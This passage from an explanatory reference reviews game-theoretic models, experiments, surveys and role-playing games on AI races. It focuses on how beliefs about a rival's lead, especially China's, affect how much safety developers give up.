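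If both teams know each other's capability, only the gap between them, ∆, matters. The laggard can overtake only by setting its safety more than ∆ below the leader's safety s, which would give it a payoff of just under s − ∆. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile when s is above ∆/e, so the leader sets its safety at ∆/e, the highest level at which the laggard has no reason to try. If ∆/e is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe. At enmity 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Two random teams are less than one point apart in three-quarters of races, so the leader takes some risk in those races, and the average risk over all possible gaps is 42%.

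The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for other settings:

| Teams | Enmity | Range of capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity nearly halves the risk whenever the teams have some information. Adding three more teams raises the risk in every column. But if ability matters enough and information is private, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak.

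Public information is sometimes safer than private information. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 0.5, the risk is 78% with private information and 67% with public information. Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three cases.

The AI race resembles the public case for commercial models, because anyone can test a new one within days of its release. It is closer to the private case for military systems and unreleased models. If the formal model is right, accurate news that China is three months behind could make the race more dangerous, because both sides would learn that they are close.

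### A leader that is wrong about the gap

The belief that authoritarian states lead in technology may be false. Neither Armstrong's model nor its main successor calculates what a leader does when it misjudges the gap, so the example below is this reference's own extension of their formulas. It isn't an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium each side has correct expectations about the other.

The example needs a rule for the laggard, which comes from Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. When the more capable side always wins, the two safety levels are

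leader: ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1

laggard: (1 − e) × ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1 − e

Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the leader is really 0.6 ahead. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the laggard chooses 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. The laggard gives up 0.6 more safety than the leader, which cancels the capability gap and leaves their scores level. The leader wins the tie, and the risk of disaster is 25%.

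Now suppose the laggard still knows the true gap and chooses 0.15, but the leader is mistaken:

| What the leader believes | Leader's safety level | Who wins | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| It leads by 0.6 (true) | 0.75 | Leader | 25% |
| It leads by 0.2 | 0.25 | Leader | 75% |
| It trails by 0.2 | 0.05 | Leader | 95% |
| It leads by 0.8 | 1 | Laggard | 85% |

The second and third rows show a simple case of the claim. The leader would have won at a safety level of 0.75, so it gains nothing from the extra risk. Critics of the race narrative worry about this kind of mistaken rush.

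The last row shows the opposite error, in which the leader is too sure of its lead. It takes every precaution, loses, and leaves the world with an AI built at a safety level of 0.15. Even if the rival noticed the overconfidence, it could raise its safety to only just under 0.4 if it still wanted to win. So the model doesn't support trying to calm people by telling them that China is hopelessly behind.

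The most dangerous belief in this example is that the race is level. A leader that believes this chooses no safety, while one that thinks it is far behind chooses a safety level of 0.2, which is still reckless. By this reasoning, American politicians who warn that China is about to catch up may do more harm than the few who say that China is already far ahead.

The same mistake is less dangerous when the rival is less hostile. At enmity 0.5, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can choose complete safety, but if it believes it is only 0.2 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.4. The risk after the mistake is then 60% instead of 75%. The rival's authoritarian character enters these formulas through enmity because, as Jervis argued, people fear losing more when the winner is unlike them.

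Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in words, noting that a country that overestimates its rival's technology may invest too much in capability, making the race riskier than one in which everyone is well informed.

### How much luck matters

In Armstrong's model a tiny advantage guarantees victory, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let the weaker side win sometimes. If k is each state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state i beats state j is

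Pr(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

This is called a contest function, and it has the same S-shape as the curve CAISI fitted to its test results. The number m measures decisiveness. At m = 0, both states are equally likely to win. A state that is 0.2 ahead in performance wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 5 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

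A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, since a country has more reason to cut corners if doing so is likely to win the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for the cases with no information and with private information. They think decisiveness is low early in a technology's life, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high once the remaining steps are clear. They cite the atomic bomb project as a race that became more decisive as it went on.

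They also find that public information can be safer than private information. In their main figure, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. At those settings, Armstrong's formulas give nearly identical risks for public and private information, about 50%, so the difference between the curves comes from decisiveness alone.

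The order flips because different states take the risks. With public information, the danger comes from pairs of states that can see they are close. Each knows exactly how much cutting safety would raise its chance of winning. From a tie, lowering safety by 0.1 raises that chance by about 38 percentage points at m = 20, but only about 5 at m = 2. As luck matters more, close rivals quickly lose the temptation to cut safety.

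With private information, the danger comes largely from weak states that fear they are behind. They don't know how far ahead their rival is, so a change in decisiveness has much less effect on what they expect to gain, and they keep taking risks even as luck becomes more important. With public information, some of them would learn that they are too far behind for the risk to be worthwhile, and some leading states would learn that they are far enough ahead to be careful.

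Whether publishing accurate comparisons of American and Chinese AI would help therefore depends on how decisive the race is. Openness could hurt if results follow predictably from computing power, because decisiveness is then probably high, but it should help if results depend on ideas that could come to either side. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that hype can also do damage, because people who wrongly believe that progress is fast and certain will behave as if decisiveness were high. A government could then make the race more dangerous even if it had no false beliefs about who is ahead.

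In a version of the model where the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, each side takes fewer precautions, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own care. At enmity 1, with no information about capabilities, a country that was already cutting corners halves its safety level if the loser's choices count for as much as the winner's. This version is probably closer to AI than the original, since a company that falls to second place doesn't stop running its models.

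In one extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, by analogy with research on how governments treat casualties in war. Autocracies in the model therefore choose lower safety levels. A democracy also chooses a lower safety level against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it has to keep up with a less cautious rival.

The rival's form of government therefore has its own effect, even if nobody thinks the rival is ahead. But this result depends on the assumption that autocrats care less about disasters, and there is no evidence for it in the model. An American government that wrongly believed this about China would lower its own safety for no good reason, even if it knew exactly how capable Chinese models are.

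### When the laggard gambles

In Armstrong's model, a close race is always more dangerous than one with a big gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe, and reaches a different result. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. One that is fairly capable and very hostile is willing to use the technology while it is still unsafe, for a chance to overtake the leader.

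If this hostile laggard catches up, it no longer needs to take such desperate risks, so the shared risk falls. A hostile rival is therefore most dangerous when it is slightly behind, which is roughly China's position on the benchmarks. On this account, American policies that aim to keep China slightly behind might create more risk than either a much larger lead or equality would.

The same logic applies to a country that only thinks it is slightly behind. If the United States led but believed China was slightly ahead, it would have the same incentive to gamble. If it believed China was far ahead, it might give up the gamble. So both this model and Armstrong's suggest that belief in a small Chinese lead is worse than belief in a large one.

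Stafford and his co-authors also warn that risk compensation can cancel some or all of the benefit of safety research. When rivals are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies somewhat safer can encourage the rivals to deploy more.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, simplify the choice to racing or pausing. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. A catastrophe can also be much worse than a rival's victory, even between the bitterest enemies, whereas Armstrong's model counts the two as equally bad at enmity 1. Losing control of a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, could harm a state much more than winning would benefit it.

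If states think racing would do them enough harm, both pause out of self-interest. If they expect less harm and are nearly level, both race, even if each expects the race to end badly. When the gap is large, a confident leader may pause while the other state keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. Under other conditions, both would prefer a joint pause, but neither trusts the other to keep it.

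Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on what they perceive. They apply this mainly to the harm from losing control, which they argue people increasingly take seriously. A government's fear of China could therefore grow without making it race harder, if its fear of the technology grew faster.

### When a belief can start a race

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows when a country's belief about its rival can change its choice. In the paper's model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one with fewer precautions. The first to build AGI gets a benefit A, and the second gets a smaller benefit B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a probability x, less than one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

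Accelerating against a rival that goes slowly raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: whatever the other does, each country does better by accelerating, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If it is less than c, the game is a coordination game, in which each country prefers to go slowly as long as the other does.

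Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Accelerating then gains a country 2 points against a slower rival. The payoffs to one country for two different costs are:

| Outcome | Cost of 1 | Cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 6 | 6 |
| It alone accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

With a cost of 1, the country accelerates whatever it expects the rival to do, so a false claim that China is accelerating would not change its choice. With a cost of 3, its choice depends on what it expects. If the rival goes slowly, the country gets 6 by going slowly too. If the rival accelerates, the country gets 3 by accelerating too and only 1 by going slowly. It should go slowly only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the rival will do the same.

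A race narrative can therefore start a race that would not otherwise have happened, but only in the coordination game. People who say racing is inevitable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. If they are right, talk about China isn't the cause of the race.

The two countries in this model are equally capable, so the relevant belief is about what the rival will do. A perceived lead matters only indirectly, for example if people take a strong Chinese AI model as proof that China is accelerating. They could be wrong, because a country can be good at AI without cutting precautions.

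Abraham and colleagues also let the countries invest over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Cooperation is easier if careful development brings large benefits before AGI arrives and AGI seems unlikely to arrive soon. A government that thinks AGI is a year away has little to gain from later rounds and more reason to defect now. Beliefs about timing can therefore speed up a race, as beliefs about the rival can.

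### "The Manhattan Trap"

Supporters of racing might reply that a close and hostile rival leaves the United States no choice. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to show that this argument is self-defeating. They grant its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

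If both are true, China should be terrified of an American project. A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent permanently might attack American data centres first, even at the risk of war. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid provoking such an attack in only three ways. First, China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. Second, the United States might keep its progress secret, but they think this is unlikely because data centres and their power use are easy to see. Third, China might think it had a good enough chance of winning the race to make an attack unnecessary.

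That last possibility requires a very close race. Both sides would then put nearly all their resources into speed, and neither would have the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety work. A close rival doesn't justify racing, because the danger of losing control rises as the danger of attack falls.

They add that a technology strong enough to defeat every other army would also give its controllers enormous power at home, which a handful of officials or executives could use against their own country's institutions. If the United States won a race meant to protect democracy from Chinese authoritarianism, it might lose its own democracy as a result.

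Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. Even weak monitoring of a treaty could give it that much confidence.

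The result depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. A supporter of racing would dispute that winning alone is worth only 2, or would say that a competent government could keep control of the technology. The argument is strongest against people who believe both that superintelligence would overpower a nuclear state and that it would be easy to control. It applies much less to someone who wants an ordinary lead in commercial and military AI, which the paper distinguishes from a race to superintelligence.

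The paper also gives an example in which the American government's decision whether to build superintelligence depends on its beliefs about China. Suppose the government thinks its superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about survival would go ahead. If it learned that China was far behind and lowered its estimate of China's chance to 5%, it would wait.

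In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less hopeful about cooperation. In his first model of the United States and China, each side's best policy is to sabotage the other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the prospect of AI-made "wonder weapons" make the contest worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse or AI with the wrong aims.

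### Races between companies

Many people blame commercial competition, not China, for the pace of AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

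A firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety changes at the same point. With few firms, more resources can reduce the risk because firms spend some of them on precautions, but with many firms they increase it. Limiting a competitor's access to chips might therefore slow it down but also reduce its spending on safety.

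Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes help everyone by committing to a slower pace, but only if its rivals can tell that the commitment is real. The rivals then feel less pressure and slow down too. Here a belief about a competitor makes the race safer, which is the opposite of its effect in the race narrative.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk may grow with the gap. The firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, and at levels in between either pattern can last.

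Suppose the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, and both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race. If they instead keep pace with safety research, which moves half as fast as AI can, their profits grow by only 5% a year. The threshold is then a 5% yearly risk of disaster from racing, above which the two firms together do better by keeping pace. Each firm might still race if it expects the other to, so both racing and keeping pace can persist at intermediate levels of risk.

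When the leader and the follower pace themselves, the follower always races to catch up. The leader goes a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. A leader that wrongly thought it was the follower would therefore keep racing when it would otherwise have paused.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that openness helps, because a firm that hides its progress can build a big lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong's model gave the opposite result, but its teams choose once and can't react. Seeing a close rival frightens them, and they can't reward it later for slowing down. AI companies release models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic on this point. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, though the players in their model are companies that want profit,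 and governments want other things as well.

### Assumptions that carry the results

The models' most important assumption for this claim is that the players are right about the facts, or at least about the odds. A team in Armstrong's private case doesn't know its rival's capability, but it knows the range of possibilities and how likely each one is. It hasn't been misled into believing that a weaker rival is ahead. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the things they leave out. The worked example above includes a false belief, but only by putting it into formulas that Emery-Xu and Armstrong derived for true beliefs.

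Nearly all the models also assume that greater safety means slower progress. In Armstrong's model, each unit of safety reduces performance by exactly one unit. If better-tested systems were also more useful, or if accidents turned the public against a careless developer, a frightened country might invest more in safety to stay ahead. Abraham and colleagues mention that accidents could slow a country down. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to related work in which states choose higher safety levels when the trade-off is nonlinear.

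The value of winning is another assumption that can't be tested mathematically. If the second country to build AGI gets most of the same benefits, then A − B is small, enmity is low, and a perceived lead has little effect on behavior. Jeffrey Ding's argument about spreading a technology through the economy would support low values for A − B and enmity. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage would choose much higher ones.

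Most of the models of international races have two players, each a single decision-maker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the United States and China as identical and gives both the same fixed rate of learning about safety, though it acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also compete. But a president can fear China while the companies that train AI systems worry more about each other. The equations also leave out elections, lobbying and bureaucratic habits, which all affect policy.

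Armstrong's model and its successor by Emery-Xu and colleagues take the race as given. Their players choose how much safety to give up but cannot stay out or change their budgets. These models can therefore explain why players drop precautions better than why a government might double its spending on data centres after reading about a new Chinese AI model.

The percentages also can't be used as forecasts, because nobody knows whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is 0.1 or 1.5 on Armstrong's scale, or whether American enmity towards China is nearer 0.3 or 0.9. Without those numbers, researchers can't say whether a false belief about China raises the risk of disaster by half a percentage point or by fifty.

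## Experiments and strategy games

Experiments can show whether real people behave like the players in the formal models. But few have varied what participants know about a rival's AI, and most participants have been members of the public.

### A race between two players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is probably the closest test of the formal models so far. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and put them in pairs. Each person played a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move advanced a company by one step, and an Unsafe move by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end.

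The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a few points in each round:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **You play Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Only the winner of a race could suffer a "setback", which meant losing all their points from that race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

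These rules reward taking a small risk. In a race that lasts nine rounds, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step, has a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. As in Armstrong's model, a tiny advantage decides the race, so it isn't surprising that players in every group chose Unsafe more than half the time.

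Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered their main predictions, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how often the player chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at either level of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

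The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, who chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This suggests that people do care about risk when the difference is large enough. But the researchers recruited that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Did falling behind make players less careful?

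After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players, using a logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changed the odds of an Unsafe move. This kind of exploratory analysis is useful for finding ideas, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction because, with enough comparisons, a few will look meaningful by chance.

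The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. A rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607), which would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%.

Being behind had a weaker effect. The odds of an Unsafe move were about 26% lower for each step that a player was ahead (coefficient −0.296). The p-value was 0.048, meaning that a result at least this strong would turn up about 5% of the time if position made no difference. That is just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and only when the regression accounts for what each player did in the first round. Without that adjustment, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and the p-value rises to 0.113.

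The figure of 26% also applies only when both players have just played Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han let the effect of position depend on the previous round, and adding up their coefficients gives a different answer for each case:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe, per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% |
| You played Safe, rival played Unsafe | −8% |
| You played Unsafe, rival played Safe | +19% |
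| Both played Unsafe | +23% |

So among players who had just taken a risk, those who were ahead were more likely to take another. One possible reason is that players get ahead by making Unsafe moves, so people who like taking risks will often be in the lead, even if leading doesn't make them reckless. When the regression estimates a single effect of position for all four cases, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but the effect is not statistically significant.

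The results are also less clear in the type of regression that the researchers had planned in advance, where the p-value is 0.057 for the rival's last move and 0.064 for position. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge in the text that they found associations, not causes, because players' positions resulted from their own earlier choices. A better test would be to give one player, chosen at random, a two-step head start and observe what both players do next.

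They also built a computer model in which strategies that earn more points spread by imitation. When the maximum risk is 10%, always playing Unsafe does best. At 60%, the best strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90% it is to start with Safe and then copy. The model roughly reproduces the pattern of the results, though it fits best when the players behave quite randomly.

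Even if the effect of position is real, it would support only part of the claim about authoritarian states. In the formal models, the side that is behind gives up more safety, and players behaved a little like that when both had been playing Safe. But the screen showed both players' exact positions, so nobody could wrongly believe they were behind. The players also didn't represent countries, democratic or authoritarian. Because everyone had a rival, the experiment can't show how much safer people would have been without one.

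The risk in the experiment was also private, in that a reckless winner hurt only themselves, whereas a disaster in Armstrong's model hurts everyone. It is hard to guess how shared risk would affect people's choices. Some might be more careful to avoid harming a stranger, while others might reason that their rival could ruin them anyway, so they may as well try to win.

The finding that players copied their rival's recklessness may matter more for the race narrative than the finding about position. If people respond this way outside the experiment, a false report that China has dropped its precautions could have the same effect as a true one. The experiment can't confirm this because players always saw their rival's real moves. A version in which some players received false or uncertain reports would test the claim much more directly.

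### Messages about an arms race with China

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tried out messages about China on the American public. In June 2018 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 adults for them. Each respondent rated either the United States or China in AI research and development, compared with other industrialised countries:

| Rating | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
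| Best in the world | 10% | 7% |
| Above average | 36% | 45% |
| Total | 46% | 52% |

Respondents rated China slightly higher than the United States, although the United States led on most measures at the time. Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the online chapter on these results, notes that the United States had 42% of the world's AI companies and China had 23%. But each respondent rated only one country, so no one compared the two directly. Someone who rated China above average might have rated the United States even higher. The clearer finding is that about half of Americans didn't think their own country was above average at AI.

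In a separate part of the survey, everyone read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the two countries. Some people then went straight to the questions. Others first read one of three short news articles:

- A nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official from the National Security Council.
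- An article on the risks of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article about common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI so that the United States wouldn't fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

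The nationalist article had no detectable effect on support for either policy. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27% according to the online chapter, but only slightly according to the summary of the full report. The Hawking article had no effect, which is odd because it warned of the same war. Perhaps people trusted Musk more on this subject, or the appeal to humanity distracted them from the danger. The Musk article's effect may also have been partly chance.

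People who had just read that America must stay ahead of China were no more supportive of military AI than people who hadn't, which on its face is evidence against the claim. However, the comparison group had also read about an arms race with China, and the policy question mentioned falling behind, so the nationalist article may have added little. The article's message also implied that America already leads, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people think China leads.

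The survey also had no questions about safety rules. A person can want more money for military AI and still want the army to test it properly. Respondents didn't even treat military investment and cooperation as opposites, and their views on the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

### What people accept when a rival has it first

Researchers have done more of this work on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human control. In a 2013 survey, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans opposed them, including most of the military personnel who took part. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) tested how firm that opposition was. Some participants answered a plain question about the weapons, while others first read a reason for having them, such as that they would protect American troops or work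 better than the alternatives.

People who had read a reason were more supportive. News about rivals had a similar effect. Horowitz later told students in a lecture that people's moral qualms disappeared when they heard that American adversaries were already developing and using the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

Carpenter objected, in *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016) and the discussion that followed, that Horowitz had given participants only reasons to support autonomous weapons. They read about military need but not, for example, harm to civilians. In *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz replied that this was deliberate, because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons and the interesting question was whether arguments in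 favour could change their minds. Horowitz also acknowledged that the participants were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to recruit, and not a cross-section of the country.

Carpenter's objection is a serious problem for the claim about AI races. People in a real debate hear about both the rival and the dangers, often from the same newspaper, so an experiment that mentions only the rival will probably exaggerate how much the rival matters.

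*AI on the Battlefield?*, a more recent and larger study, surveyed 2,500 Americans and also found more support for developing lethal autonomous weapons among those who learned that either rivals or allies were already doing so. Gallup found a similar shift in an ordinary poll, where support rose from 39% to 53% if other nations developed such weapons first. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, competition from other countries made no difference to people's support for global cooperation to limit AI in war.

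The result about allies weakens the case that fear of dictatorships drives the AI race, since Americans have little reason to fear a British weapon. Some people may find a weapon more acceptable once respectable countries are building it, or may dislike their own army being out of date. An authoritarian rival could still cause a stronger reaction than an ally does, but much of the effect might remain if China were a democracy.

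Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in which the kind of enemy also had no significant effect. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and two colleagues asked people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about using autonomous weapons, and varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Both opponents were clearly hostile, so the experiment didn't compare a frightening rival with a harmless one. The researchers also varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and people responded to that in much the same way in all four countries.

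Weapons may also be a special case. An army buys many of its weapons to counter someone else's, so a rival's progress is a more obvious reason to want more weapons than to release a chatbot early. For AI in general, the public seems to prefer caution. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studied opinion in seven countries, including the United States and China, using a conjoint experiment, in which people judge policies with randomly combined features. On average, people favoured safety over innovation whatever the AI was for, and preferred international rules to national ones. A warning about China would have to outweigh this preference for safety to make voters want fewer precautions.

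### Role-playing the race

Players in a strategy game can negotiate, spy on each other and change their minds, whereas people answering a survey decide alone and never see the consequences. The best-documented strategy game about AI is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing in 2018. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

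Most games had eight to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. The players came from university courses, think tanks, AI companies, insurers and other groups. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone who was working, or training to work, on AI or its governance.

Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything from offering visas to blockading Taiwan, and divides its research effort among AI projects, including work on safety. Teams commit to their choices before they see anyone else's, and can keep some secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The teams are working towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such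 a system, another roll determines whether it is safe.

In "quite a few games", according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the side that was behind attacked near the end to keep the leader from reaching transformative AI. For example, China and Tencent might discover that Alphabet was close and launch a cyberattack to halt the project or steal the technology. The facilitators became much more worried that an AI race could lead to a war. Katzke and Futerman predicted this kind of attack from states that expected to lose their nuclear deterrent, but most of the other formal models leave such attacks out.

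Companies neglected safety too. They told governments how important it was, but often left their own safety work until the last moment. The facilitators offered almost every team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. Teams sometimes agreed to pause earlier, and those games tended to go better. But when governments signed a treaty to slow down, at least one party usually broke it secretly.

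Fear of China doesn't seem to have been the main reason for this neglect. When the technology companies made their research public, they almost always began to race each other, whatever the governments were doing. The facilitators thought that the players running China took safety at least as seriously as those running the United States, and that the companies were the least responsible. Sometimes two American companies raced each other so carelessly that China attacked them. Commercial competition therefore seems to explain the race better than a perceived Chinese lead does.

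These impressions are weak evidence, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues largely admit. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, judged what each action achieved and then reported what usually happened. They kept written records of only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied on memory for most of the rest. They rarely give counts, so "quite a few" attacks could mean six or 20.

The game's design also encourages some of the players' behaviour. Each team has victory conditions, and a team that waits may lose. The players don't have to live in the world they create, so they risk little by gambling on the last turn. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, though real progress then turned out to be about as fast.

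The players were also mostly Europeans and Americans, even those playing China, and the facilitators noticed that many of them were less comfortable in Chinese roles. When a British student playing a Chinese official orders an attack on Alphabet, the order may show only what British students expect Chinese officials to do. That expectation could affect how real American officials behave if they share it, but it isn't evidence about China.

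The facilitators had no comparison group, which is the biggest gap for this question. They never gave two sets of players the same situation and told only one set that it was behind. A runner-up might have attacked because it was behind, because it was running out of turns or because it disliked the other team.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have changed what officials believe about a rival's lead and then measured how much safety they would give up. Zhang and Dafoe suggested studying how accurate information about American and Chinese AI affects public opinion, which is close to the first step. Such a study would be much more useful with people who write the rules or approve the releases.

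The experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could ask congressional staff, defence officials and managers at AI companies to imagine that an American company is about to release a powerful model and that its safety testers want three more months. Half the participants would read that the best Chinese model is eight months behind, and the other half that it is two months behind. Everyone would then say how much extra testing they would allow. If the claim is right, participants who were told the gap is two months should allow less.

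The researchers wouldn't need to deceive anyone, because both figures are real estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the longer one from CAISI and the shorter one from DeepSeek. Each group could read one estimate with its source, and the researchers could show everyone both at the end.

Researchers could test whether authoritarianism matters by varying the rival. Some participants could read that the competitor is a French company, and others that it is another American one. If participants cut testing time just as much for a French rival as for a Chinese one, the rival's form of government has little effect on their decision. The researchers would also need to test more than two sizes of gap between the rivals. Armstrong's model predicts the most danger when rivals are level, which an experiment comparing only a large American lead with a large Chinese one could miss.

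Officials would be harder to study than the public because there are fewer of them, they are busy, and some have access to secret intelligence that they trust more than what they read in a survey. The researchers would have to ask participants what they believed about China before and after reading, to check whether the information had changed their minds. Even then, the answers might not match what officials would do in practice, since writing "one month" on a form is easier than overruling a real safety team.

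A strategy game could make the choice feel more real. The people who run Intelligence Rising could give randomly chosen groups an intelligence briefing that puts China either just ahead or well behind, then measure how much research effort each American team devotes to safety. But it took them almost four years to run 43 games, and splitting that many between two briefings would be enough to detect only a large difference.

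## Surveys of who people think is ahead and whether they want to race

Two polls from June 2026 disagree about which country Americans think is ahead in AI. In a poll by Public First, a London consultancy, 51% of Americans named the United States and 24% named China (Chen, *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, 2026). Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, interviewed Americans the following week, and 12% named the United States and 36% named China (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026).

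Pew's polling suggests that the belief that China leads is common in the United States, but Public First's suggests that only a minority holds it and that most people think their own country is winning.

### Why the two polls disagree

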